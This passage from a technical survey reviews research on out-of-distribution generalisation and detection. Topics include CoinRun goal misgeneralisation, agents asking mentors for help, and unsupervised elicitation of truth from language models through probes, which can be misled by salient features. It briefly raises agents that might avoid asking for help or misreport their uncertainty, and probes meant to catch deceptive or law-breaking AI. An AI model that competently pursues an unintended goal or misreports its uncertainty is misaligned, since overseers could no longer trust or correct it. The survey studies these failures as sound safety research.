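Lee, Yao and Finn suggest that the developer can instead choose without target labels, by looking at which part of a source picture each head relies on. In the pictures of digits and vehicles, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person who knew the task was to recognise vehicles could easily choose between them. That person's choice supplies much the same information as a label would.

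### Several environments, or a better assumption

Labelled data from several environments can sometimes make it possible to choose between the rules in advance. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation on which a single head is optimal in every environment. Suppose shape always predicts the label, but the usual background is 80% reliable in one country and 90% in another. A single head on shape is then optimal in both countries, while no single head on the background is.

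But if every cow stands on grass in both countries, both the background and shape pass the test. Invariant risk minimisation is therefore better suited to features whose reliability varies between environments than to features that are equally reliable in all of them. Its practical record is also mixed. In comparisons on DomainBed, a benchmark for methods that learn from several environments, plain training on the pooled data was hard to beat.

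Developers can also build in their own assumptions, for example by recolouring the training digits at random. D'Amour and colleagues recommend designing constraints for each application, and their results suggest that such constraints need not reduce accuracy on the source data.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Agents face the same ambiguity when two goals earn the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

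In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's behaviour to earn more reward. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward.

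When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end, still handling the obstacles well. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent earns little reward because it competently pursues a different objective. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so training had favoured colour over shape.

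A few exceptions in the training data can make a large difference, with the reward on those exceptions acting as a label. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the CoinRun agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the target was cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

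Armstrong and Gorman's concept extrapolation applies the idea behind DivDis to goals, by looking for goals that fit the training rewards but differ in the new environment. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way generalised to the intended goal. The agent continued to learn on levels with moved coins, but received no reward information there.

That result is encouraging, but the levels alone cannot have determined the goal, because a developer who wanted the agent to reach the right-hand end could have supplied the same rewards and levels. Something in the method must bias the agent towards the coin, and a developer needs a reason to expect that bias to be right in the next game.

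### When to ask for help

An agent that noticed the misplaced coin could ask someone what to do. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could use OOD detection to decide when to ask. They trained one agent with the coin always on the right and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

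Five of the methods for deciding when to ask used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as when its most likely action had a low probability. Two others used Deep-SVDD, which learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and flags those that land far from it. One applied it to the raw image and the other to the agent's own representation. All seven methods did better than never asking. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat the five uncertainty methods and roughly matched Deep-SVDD.

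The timing of the requests for help explains much of this. The uncertain agent rarely asked when it came to the coin, and asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had already run past the coin. The version of Deep-SVDD that used the agent's representation asked throughout the level, but the researchers found no connection between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems directly on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The system given the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The system given only the first agent's representation called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than with it absent (13.4%). It mostly did so near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Both systems did far better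 than any of the earlier methods.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's representation does not capture the coin at all. This would be a serious obstacle for any detector that relies on the representation, but the evidence is indirect. The second system may have ignored information about the coin because ledges were an easier guide, which would be another case of simplicity bias. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than it would have with an invisible coin. Training a simple classifier to find the coin from the representation would be a more direct test.

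Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a 2026 follow-up in which the expert plays the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Deep-SVDD and an ensemble did no better than a baseline that asked at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were the maximum probability and a "heuristic" that asks with a fixed probability at every step, which is essentially the 2024 study's random baseline.

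The heuristic uses no information about the game, but it makes the agent more likely to ask for help on levels that last longer. With a 1% chance at each step, the agent asks for help on 39% of levels that last 50 steps and on more than 99% of those that last 500. A long level is a sign that the agent has missed the coin. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm. If the wall killed the agent, the request would come too late.

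He suggests that standard detectors do poorly because a small yellow object in a new place is subtler than the changes they usually have to detect. Even the best methods had only moderate success.

### What asking can guarantee

Plaut proposes more broadly that agents should recognise unfamiliar or uncertain situations and ask for help, acting cautiously until it arrives. In his example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop now finds a vase in the way. The training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, so someone has to tell the robot. A robot that asks only when it needs to know requires much less supervision than one under constant watch.

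Trial and error is not a safe way to choose if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a reward of 0 at every later step. Without further information, no algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent learns which action was right only after taking one.

A mentor who demonstrates the right action removes this obstacle. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with such a mentor can keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear, even if mistakes are irreversible. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, and "sublinear" means that the average per step approaches zero over time. For example, if the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times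 in its first million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

The proof assumes local generalisation, which means that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably as the similarity falls. It also assumes that the agent can measure this similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. In CoinRun, the coin occupies only a few pixels, so a level with the coin in the middle looks almost the same as a familiar one, although the agent should act differently. An agent that measured similarity by pixels would see no need to ask. The guarantee therefore depends on a measure of similarity that already reflects which differences matter for the task.

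An agent that pursues the wrong goal might also avoid asking, or misreport its uncertainty. Plaut accepts this and presents his approach as part of training rather than as a way to catch misbehaviour after deployment.

If no mentor is available, the agent can stop. Plaut and colleagues tested this on 12 language models, each carrying out 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. Instructing the models to quit if they could not rule out harmful consequences raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and reduced the helpfulness score by 0.03. Only mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut notes that the experiment does not show whether the option of quitting caused the improvement or whether any instruction to be careful would have done the same.

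## Drawing correct answers from language models without labels

A developer may have nobody to ask who can tell whether a long proof is sound or whether a script hides malware. A language model trained on a huge collection of text might represent the answer anyway. But it also learns to reproduce common mistakes, because it is trained to imitate what people write.

Unsupervised elicitation tries to obtain correct answers using only the pretrained model and the hard questions, which serve as an unlabelled target. Easy-to-hard generalisation instead trains the model only on easier questions that people can label, which serve as a labelled source, and relies on what the model learns carrying over to the hard questions.

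Unsupervised elicitation has an advantage over the methods in the two-worlds proof because the model has already trained on text by people who often knew what they were writing about. That text supplies much of the information that labels would. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes such methods as unsupervised on their own but semi-supervised as part of the full training pipeline.

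### Pairs of opposite answers

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". For "Are cats mammals?", the first text is true and the second false. The developer runs both texts through the model and records its internal activations, then trains a small linear classifier, called a probe, to estimate from each text's activations the probability that the text is true.

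Call these probabilities p₊ for the "Yes" text and p₋ for the "No" text. The probe learns without labels by minimising a loss with two terms:

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term on the right lowers the loss as the smaller probability approaches 0. If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

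The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, "Yes" or "No". To remove this difference from the activations, the developer subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. The loss does not determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever reading was more accurate, which requires labels, although they describe a way to choose without labels in principle.

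Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment to balance their answers, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested the models with a series of wrongly answered questions placed before the real one. For one model, this reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So a probe can sometimes recover correct answers that the model's output does not give.

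Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. Suppose a developer adds "banana" to the end of half the texts and "shed" to the others, using the same word for both texts in a pair:

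| Question | Right answer | Added word | p₊ and p₋, truth probe | p₊ and p₋, banana probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Banana | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | Banana | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | Yes | Shed | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | Shed | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Each pair of probabilities adds up to one and contains a zero, so both probes have a loss of zero. The banana probe's output flips between the two texts in a pair, as the truth value does, but it doesn't depend on any facts about cats or Paris. The theorem shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to represent them, or training might favour the truth probe for some other reason.

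### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tried the banana experiment on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. With the added words, CCS classified the reviews no better than chance, but in many training runs it identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, two standard methods without a consistency condition, also found the added word.

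Real datasets rarely contain random words such as "banana", so another version inserted a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt encouraged this by describing Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when her opinion was repeated several times. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer, rather than her beliefs.

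In a subtler test, Alice answered questions about the topic of a text correctly unless the topic was a company. The prompt did not give her answer to the final question. Nearly half of the CCS runs predicted her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means still mostly gave the right answer.

CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that much of CCS's success comes from comparing paired texts, and little from its consistency condition.

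Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns the reply that a model has only a few truth-like features, so a developer could list them and pick the right one. They answer that many such features would be useful to a model, because predicting internet text is easier with a representation of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Even if there are many candidates, a few well-chosen labels can eliminate most of them. The main obstacle may instead be separating the truth from what experts believe, because the two differ only on questions that experts get wrong, and experts cannot supply the correct labels for those questions.

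### Labels that predict one another

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) add a stronger condition. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others.

Their example has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four labellings remain. A labelling that favours honesty but also hacked tests follows no obvious idea of harmlessness, so three of its labels would be a poor guide to the fourth. Favouring honesty and correct code is coherent, and so is favouring lying and hacked tests. The model gives the first a higher probability because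 it has learned how people use the word "harmless". The wording of the task can therefore determine which answer means "true", which the CCS loss cannot do.

ICM gives a set of labels the score:

α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The constant α sets the balance between predictability and logical consistency. Without the logical constraints, ICM could get a good score by giving every example the same label, and it almost always did so in tests on one dataset.

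Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with a few examples, typically eight, labelled at random. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks during the search. With the published settings, at the first step ICM has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5, and at the thousandth step it has a 2% chance. It can also revisit earlier labels, and starting with entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately.

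The developer then fine-tunes the model on the labels it has produced. The table compares the results with fine-tuning on labels from outside and with CCS:

| Task | ICM | Outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
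| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

The outside labels for Alpaca came from one person per example, while the other three tasks used the benchmarks' own answers. The blog task comes closest to the intended use, because the five people recruited by Wen and colleagues were right only about 60% of the time. ICM obtained much better answers from the model than these people could have taught it to give.

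They also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they are weaker evidence than human judgments or checks against known answers would be.

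ICM can find only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning prominent in how it represents the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the work, they add that people must still provide a task description or a set of principles, because the method gives limited control over the resulting model.

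In one of their control experiments, labels from ICM worked better as examples in a prompt than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. That is useful if the model's understanding is right, but if it is slightly wrong, the errors will follow a consistent pattern and a coherence score will not reveal them.

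*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* defends coherence on theoretical grounds as a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from overfitting to its labels. It argues that a pretrained model is the best practical approximation to the process that generated the data, and so the best available guide to which behaviour is plausible. The argument explains why coherent labels are often accurate, but that process also includes people's shared mistakes, and a widespread false belief can be as coherent as the truth.

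### How much of the success needs the search

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) compared ICM with simpler methods on the same datasets. On Alpaca, a model shown one example with a random label came within a percentage point of the accuracy it reached with several correctly labelled examples. Evidently, the model needed the example only to learn the task's format. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and 68% with correct ones, but using the model's own answers as examples in a second round closed most of that gap.

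Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's results with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They would have needed ground-truth labels to find the peak and stop there. They confirmed their settings with ICM's developers, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

They also found that the TruthfulQA test, which offers several answers to each question, leaked information about the true labels. The consistency check required two answers to have the same label whenever their true labels matched, so five wrong answers to a question had to be labelled all right or all wrong. One obviously false answer was then enough to label the other four. This leak may account for some of the 90.9% in the table.

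Even without such a leak, the wording of the answers can reveal which are correct. *Judging by the Cover* (September 2026) studies how to clean truthfulness benchmarks of surface cues such as negation, hedging and length. It includes a control set of 182 questions with naturally written answers, to check whether the cleaning does harm where those cues are absent.

Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that, on these datasets, matching the accuracy of training on a few thousand correct labels is not very difficult. With the full training sets, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten more points, while the simple methods mostly either failed to improve or collapsed. The researchers had not tested whether ICM would do better. The datasets were also idealised, since they were roughly balanced, every question had a definite answer, and no other feature was more salient than the truth.

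### Professors, politics and malicious commands

Much of the same team then removed those three conveniences in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). They tested prompting methods and probes on two sizes of Llama 3.1. They did not test ICM, but included the less compute-intensive method of repeatedly using the model's own answers as examples. For easy-to-hard generalisation, they trained a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers.

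Canavan and colleagues first tested features that a method might pick up instead of the truth. Each item presented two solutions to a mathematics problem, one of them correct, and a sentence reporting a professor's answer, which matched one of the two at random. This sentence lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Changing the punctuation of a randomly chosen solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. They think that a professor's view is more salient to the model than exclamation marks or verb tenses.

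A test with real political statements was more worrying, because nobody had added the competing feature to the data. Although the prompt clearly asked whether each statement was factually correct, all but one of the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Similarly, even when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

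The second challenge was an unbalanced training set, which should make CCS and PCA less accurate because of the subtraction step. Suppose a feature is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. If half of the claims are correct, the "Yes" texts average 0 and subtraction changes nothing. If every claim is correct, every "Yes" text has the value +1, and subtracting the average leaves 0 for all of them, so the step removes the information about truth along with the effect of the last word.

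The results only partly fit this explanation. On mathematics, both probes got significantly worse when every training solution was correct, but did as well as before or better when every solution was wrong. The same calculation predicts failure in both cases, so something else must be preserving the information.

Canavan and colleagues also used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. In practice, nearly all the available examples would be safe. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75 for telling safe sequences from malicious ones. The probe trained on number comparisons, a very different task, reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

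The third challenge was questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about how things ought to be. A good method would give solutions scores near the extremes and political claims scores in the middle. They measured relative confidence, the share of the variance in an equal mixture of the two that comes from variation among the mathematics scores:

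relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(mixture)

If the mathematics scores are split evenly between +1 and −1 and every political claim scores 0, this percentage is 100%. If the political scores are also split evenly between +1 and −1, it falls to 50%. It can fall further if a method separates the two kinds of question, for example to 25% if the political scores move up to 1 and 3.

No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The methods fell short for different reasons. CCS largely separated mathematics from politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's summary of the study, reports that the method reusing the model's own answers marked all the politically liberal claims as correct.

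### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues had hoped that combining many probes would help, since one might track the truth even if the most prominent did not. They combined up to 256 random probes or PCA directions. In one version, each new probe got a weight of +1 if it agreed with the existing group on most examples and −1 otherwise. In another, probes that did better on the easy labelled questions got more weight, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. They also trained a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together.

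The gains were inconsistent. On the political statements, only groups of PCA probes avoided following political leaning, and they failed to do so on the online comments. One such group, weighted by the easy labels, was also rather inaccurate on the mathematics in the third challenge. The earlier *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the paired texts into clusters and subtracts a separate average for each, to remove salient features other than truth. Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable improvement from this method when the prompt included the professor's answer.

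The researchers conclude that no technique performed reliably well on any of the three challenges. They gave the unsupervised probes an advantage by using the correct answers to decide which end of each probe meant "true", and they did not test any methods that fine-tune the model. They also call some of their datasets unrealistic, particularly the mixture of mathematics and politics.

A developer using these methods as intended would lack the correct answers needed to discover such failures. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a system meant to detect AIs breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. If it tracked some feature other than truth, the failure might "remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". Testing it on questions that people can answer would not be enough, because a probe that tracks what people believe differs from a truth probe only on questions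 that people get wrong. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing on datasets with known answers that reproduce the difficulties of the real application, although they warn that real tasks may bring other difficulties.

### Labels from the wrong questions

Labels on easier questions can fail in the same way. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction, then tested them on different kinds of instruction. They built 69 such distribution shifts and collected 15 hard ones into a benchmark.

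Some models appeared to transfer very well. One fine-tuned on labelled Python problems was 84% accurate on questions about American history, and one fine-tuned on easy visual puzzles was 75% accurate on much harder ones. But after training on ordinary instructions, models often preferred a disobedient response if the prompt included an offer of $100 for disobeying. They also preferred accurate answers when the instructions explicitly called for inaccurate ones. These models had apparently learned to favour responses common in internet text, which in the training data were usually also the ones that followed instructions. The training data therefore underspecified what the models should learn, even though every example was labelled.

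The method with the best average score on the benchmark uses labelled examples to find a direction in the model's activations. It was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. On average, it closed about a quarter of the gap between the untrained model and a model trained on the target's own labels. Standard fine-tuning closed about a twelfth of that gap, although the fine-tuned model was 94% accurate on the kinds of instruction it had trained on.

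Clymer and colleagues chose shifts on which standard fine-tuning did badly, so six failures out of 15 is not an estimate of how often easy-to-hard training fails in general. The models date from 2023, and the larger ones did better on broad changes of subject. On average they did no better on the shifts designed to expose particular mistakes, so scale alone may not solve the problem. The benchmark barred methods from clustering the target examples, so it did not test whether having many of them at once would help.

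Better-chosen labels can rule out some of the competing rules. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes training data for a probe meant to distinguish honest from deceptive statements. The data pair a true statement, such as that Krasnodar is in Russia, with a false one, and include negated versions of both. In other examples, the model is told to give the wrong answer, for instance to always answer "No" when the right answer is "Yes", but the factually correct answer is still labelled "honest". A probe that tracked obedience would get all of these examples wrong. But the developer had to think of obedience as a possible rule before adding them, just as the developer who pasted animals onto new backgrounds had to suspect the background.

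## Whether better detection costs generalisation

Training a network to generalise out of distribution may make it worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and vice versa. Domain-adversarial training, for example, is designed to make source and target inputs hard to tell apart, whereas a detector must distinguish them.

### Features that hide the shift

Suppose a representation gives source and target inputs exactly the same distribution of features. Any score calculated from those features, such as confidence, energy or the Mahalanobis distance, then has the same distribution for both, so its AUROC is 0.5.

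If the match is imperfect, let t be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of feature values. No threshold can make the share of target inputs flagged exceed the share of source inputs flagged by more than t, and the AUROC is at most:

1 − (1 − t)²/2

With t = 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595.

This theorem concerns a single set of features, so the developer can still run a detector on the raw image, an earlier layer or a second network. If cows appear at dusk, for example, the detector can measure brightness even if the classifier doesn't use it. One representation can even serve both purposes, as Shen and colleagues' features did by keeping information about both class and domain. Detection and generalisation also don't conflict if the detector only has to find new classes, because the features of cows can match across lighting conditions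 and still differ from those of a bear.

Li and colleagues point out that developers build some of this invariance into ordinary networks. Developers use convolutional layers so that a network responds similarly to an object wherever it appears in a picture, and train it on altered pictures so that its answer stays the same despite the changes. Using the network's predictions to detect covariate shift therefore works against its design.

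How much this trade-off matters depends on which inputs the model should answer. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* argues that in high-risk uses, a model should flag some covariate-shifted inputs instead of trying to generalise to them. Flagging an input is therefore useful when ink hides a skin lesion, but undesirable when a photograph of a cat is slightly noisy.

### Training a classifier to be unsure

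Outlier exposure creates doubt on purpose. The developer collects pictures that belong to none of the known classes, called outliers, and trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on them. The loss is:

average CE(f(x), y) on source examples + α × average CE(f(x′), uniform) on outliers

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and α sets the weight of the second term. With ten classes, an outlier adds 4.15 to the second average if the network gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. If every class gets 0.1, the outlier adds 2.30, the minimum. The outliers need no class labels, but the developer has to make sure they don't belong to the known classes.

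A network can become less confident without becoming less accurate. Suppose a certain feature value occurs only in cats among the source pictures, and is eight times as common among the outliers as among the source pictures. With α = 0.5 and ten classes, the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.28 and each other class 0.08. The network is much less confident, but it still answers correctly because "cat" remains the most probable class.

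The danger is greater in parts of feature space that contain outliers but no source pictures. The loss there favours giving every class a probability of 0.1. If a noisy picture of a cat has features similar to those of the outliers, the network may fail to classify it correctly, when it would otherwise have done so by generalising from clean pictures.

To measure how outlier exposure affects generalisation, Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without it and another with it, using the TIN-597 collection as outliers. They averaged the results over three random seeds. Exposure improved detection on most of six collections of unfamiliar images, but not on handwritten digits, perhaps because digits look so different from the outliers. Accuracy fell by over 10% under covariate shift, which they tested with two other collections of photographs containing CIFAR-10's classes and with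 CIFAR-10 pictures altered by 15 kinds of corruption. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures also fell.

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* that a network can overfit to the outliers it trains on, which fits the failure on digits. In their two-dimensional example, a network trained with ten classes of outlier missed some OOD regions, and training with 1,000 classes improved detection. They prove that adding new kinds of outlier cannot raise an upper bound on the detection error, although the error itself could still rise.

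Diverse outliers are expensive to collect, so Yao and colleagues blend pairs of existing ones. This reduced FPR95 by 24.4% on CIFAR-10 and 43.8% on CIFAR-100, relative to earlier methods. The method assumes that a blend of two kinds of outlier belongs to neither kind.

### Accuracy lost to slight noise

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, compared several detectors by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 test pictures and measuring how often the classifier still named the right object. The outliers came from a shrunken version of ImageNet, and FPR95 is an average over six collections of unfamiliar pictures:

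| Method | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, noisy pictures | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, maximum softmax probability | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Ordinary training, Mahalanobis distance | 96.1% | 87.4% | 32.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Energy-based training with outliers | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| POEM, which selects useful outliers | 94.3% | 78.9% | 3.3% |
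| An earlier Bayesian method | 95.7% | 85.5% | 4.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Outlier exposure hardly changed accuracy on clean images but reduced it by nearly 15 percentage points on noisy ones, so a developer who tested only on clean images would miss most of the loss.

The first two rows use the same classifier, so switching to the Mahalanobis distance improved detection without changing any of the classifier's answers. The loss of accuracy comes from retraining the classifier, and its size depends on the data. With TIN-597 as the outliers, accuracy on noisy pictures after outlier exposure was 80.5%. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure reduced accuracy very little (74.8% both with and without it, to one decimal place), but it also improved detection much less, with FPR95 falling only from 58.2% to 53.6%.

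Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of the detection term. For energy-based training, the smallest weight cut FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.7%, while the error rate on noisy pictures stayed at about 9.5%. The largest weight cut FPR95 to 6.1% but raised the error rate to 24.4%. A developer can therefore sometimes get part of the improvement in detection with almost no increase in the error rate. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the main comparison, where the error rate without the detection term was higher.

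Their explanation, the "sensitive-robust dilemma", is that training for doubt about new classes also creates doubt about altered pictures of familiar ones. For outlier exposure, they prove a lower bound:

loss on shifted inputs ≥ C − √(2 × (detection loss − log K)) − 2d

The detection loss is the cross-entropy on new classes in the outlier exposure formula. The bound rises as detection training lowers this loss towards its minimum, log K, where K is the number of classes. C depends on the available models and the two distributions. The distance d measures how much more two models can disagree about shifted familiar inputs than about new classes. If d is small, a model that is unsure about the new classes must also be unsure about the shifted inputs.

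Zhang and colleagues expect d to be limited because new classes are so varied that some of them will resemble shifted familiar inputs. But a flexible network could treat the two groups quite differently, which would make d large and the bound weak. The bound also applies to cross-entropy, not the error rate. A correct answer given with a probability of 0.28 has a loss of 1.27, compared with 0.09 for a correct answer given with a probability of 0.91. The theorem therefore explains how one kind of training loss can do harm, but it does not show that every detector must reduce accuracy.

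### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose decoupled uncertainty learning, which lets a network flag an unfamiliar input without changing its answer. The network outputs a positive number for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The average of this distribution gives the answer, and its spread, called distributional uncertainty, gives the detection score.

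Suppose the numbers for "cow" and "camel" are 90 and 10 for one picture, and 9 and 1 for another. The probability of "cow" averages 0.9 for both pictures, but its standard deviation is 0.03 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A detector can therefore treat the second picture as less familiar while the classifier gives the same answer to both.

The developer fine-tunes a trained classifier to keep classifying source pictures correctly, increase the spread on outliers, and keep the average class probabilities on outliers close to their original values. Outlier exposure would instead push those averages towards equal probabilities.

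As the last row of the table shows, this method kept accuracy on noisy pictures at 88.0% and reduced FPR95 to 5.9%. With CIFAR-100 as the source, FPR95 fell from 74.6% to 12.5%, and accuracy on noisy pictures was 56.3%, compared with 56.0% for ordinary training. The standard deviation of that 56.3% accuracy was 3.3 points, so the result suggests no large loss but doesn't establish an improvement.

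A further experiment helps identify the cause of the dilemma. Adding the third goal to energy-based training raised accuracy on noisy pictures from 79.0% to 87.5%, while FPR95 rose only from 3.6% to 6.2%. Adding it to outlier exposure also restored accuracy, to 87.4%, but FPR95 rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. Outlier exposure detects new classes by making the class probabilities equal, which the third goal discourages.

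The method still needs outliers, and random noise is a mild test of generalisation. Zhang and colleagues note that their analysis does not directly cover networks with a separate output for detection.

### Learning from mixed deployment data

A deployed classifier receives plenty of unlabelled inputs, which the developer could use to improve both detection and generalisation. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) model these inputs as a mixture of ordinary source inputs, shifted inputs from known classes, and inputs from new classes. No label shows which of these groups an input belongs to.

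An earlier method, WOODS, assumes that the unlabelled deployment data contains no shifted inputs from known classes, such as noisy images of cats. It trains a detector to flag as many deployment inputs as possible while flagging few labelled source inputs. If the deployment data does contain noisy cats, WOODS trains the detector to flag them along with the new classes, which reduces the logits that the classifier needs to recognise them.

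Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, adds a margin by requiring labelled source inputs to have an energy below some negative number, not just below the threshold of 0. This pushes the detector's boundary further from the source inputs, so nearby shifted inputs are more likely to stay on the familiar side and be classified correctly.

In a two-class version, let the logits be f/2 and −f/2, so that f is their difference. Suppose every shifted input has a source input of the same class close to it in the representation, and that f changes by at most 2 over that distance. If f has the correct sign and a magnitude above 2 for every source input, then every shifted input is also classified correctly. A magnitude above 2 is equivalent to an energy below −log(e + 1/e), or about −1.13.

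Bai and colleagues prove a result of this kind, but it does not cover detection. In their simplified model, the energy is never above −log 2, or about −0.69, so a detector with its threshold at 0 would accept every input. The evidence that SCONE can do both tasks comes from experiments.

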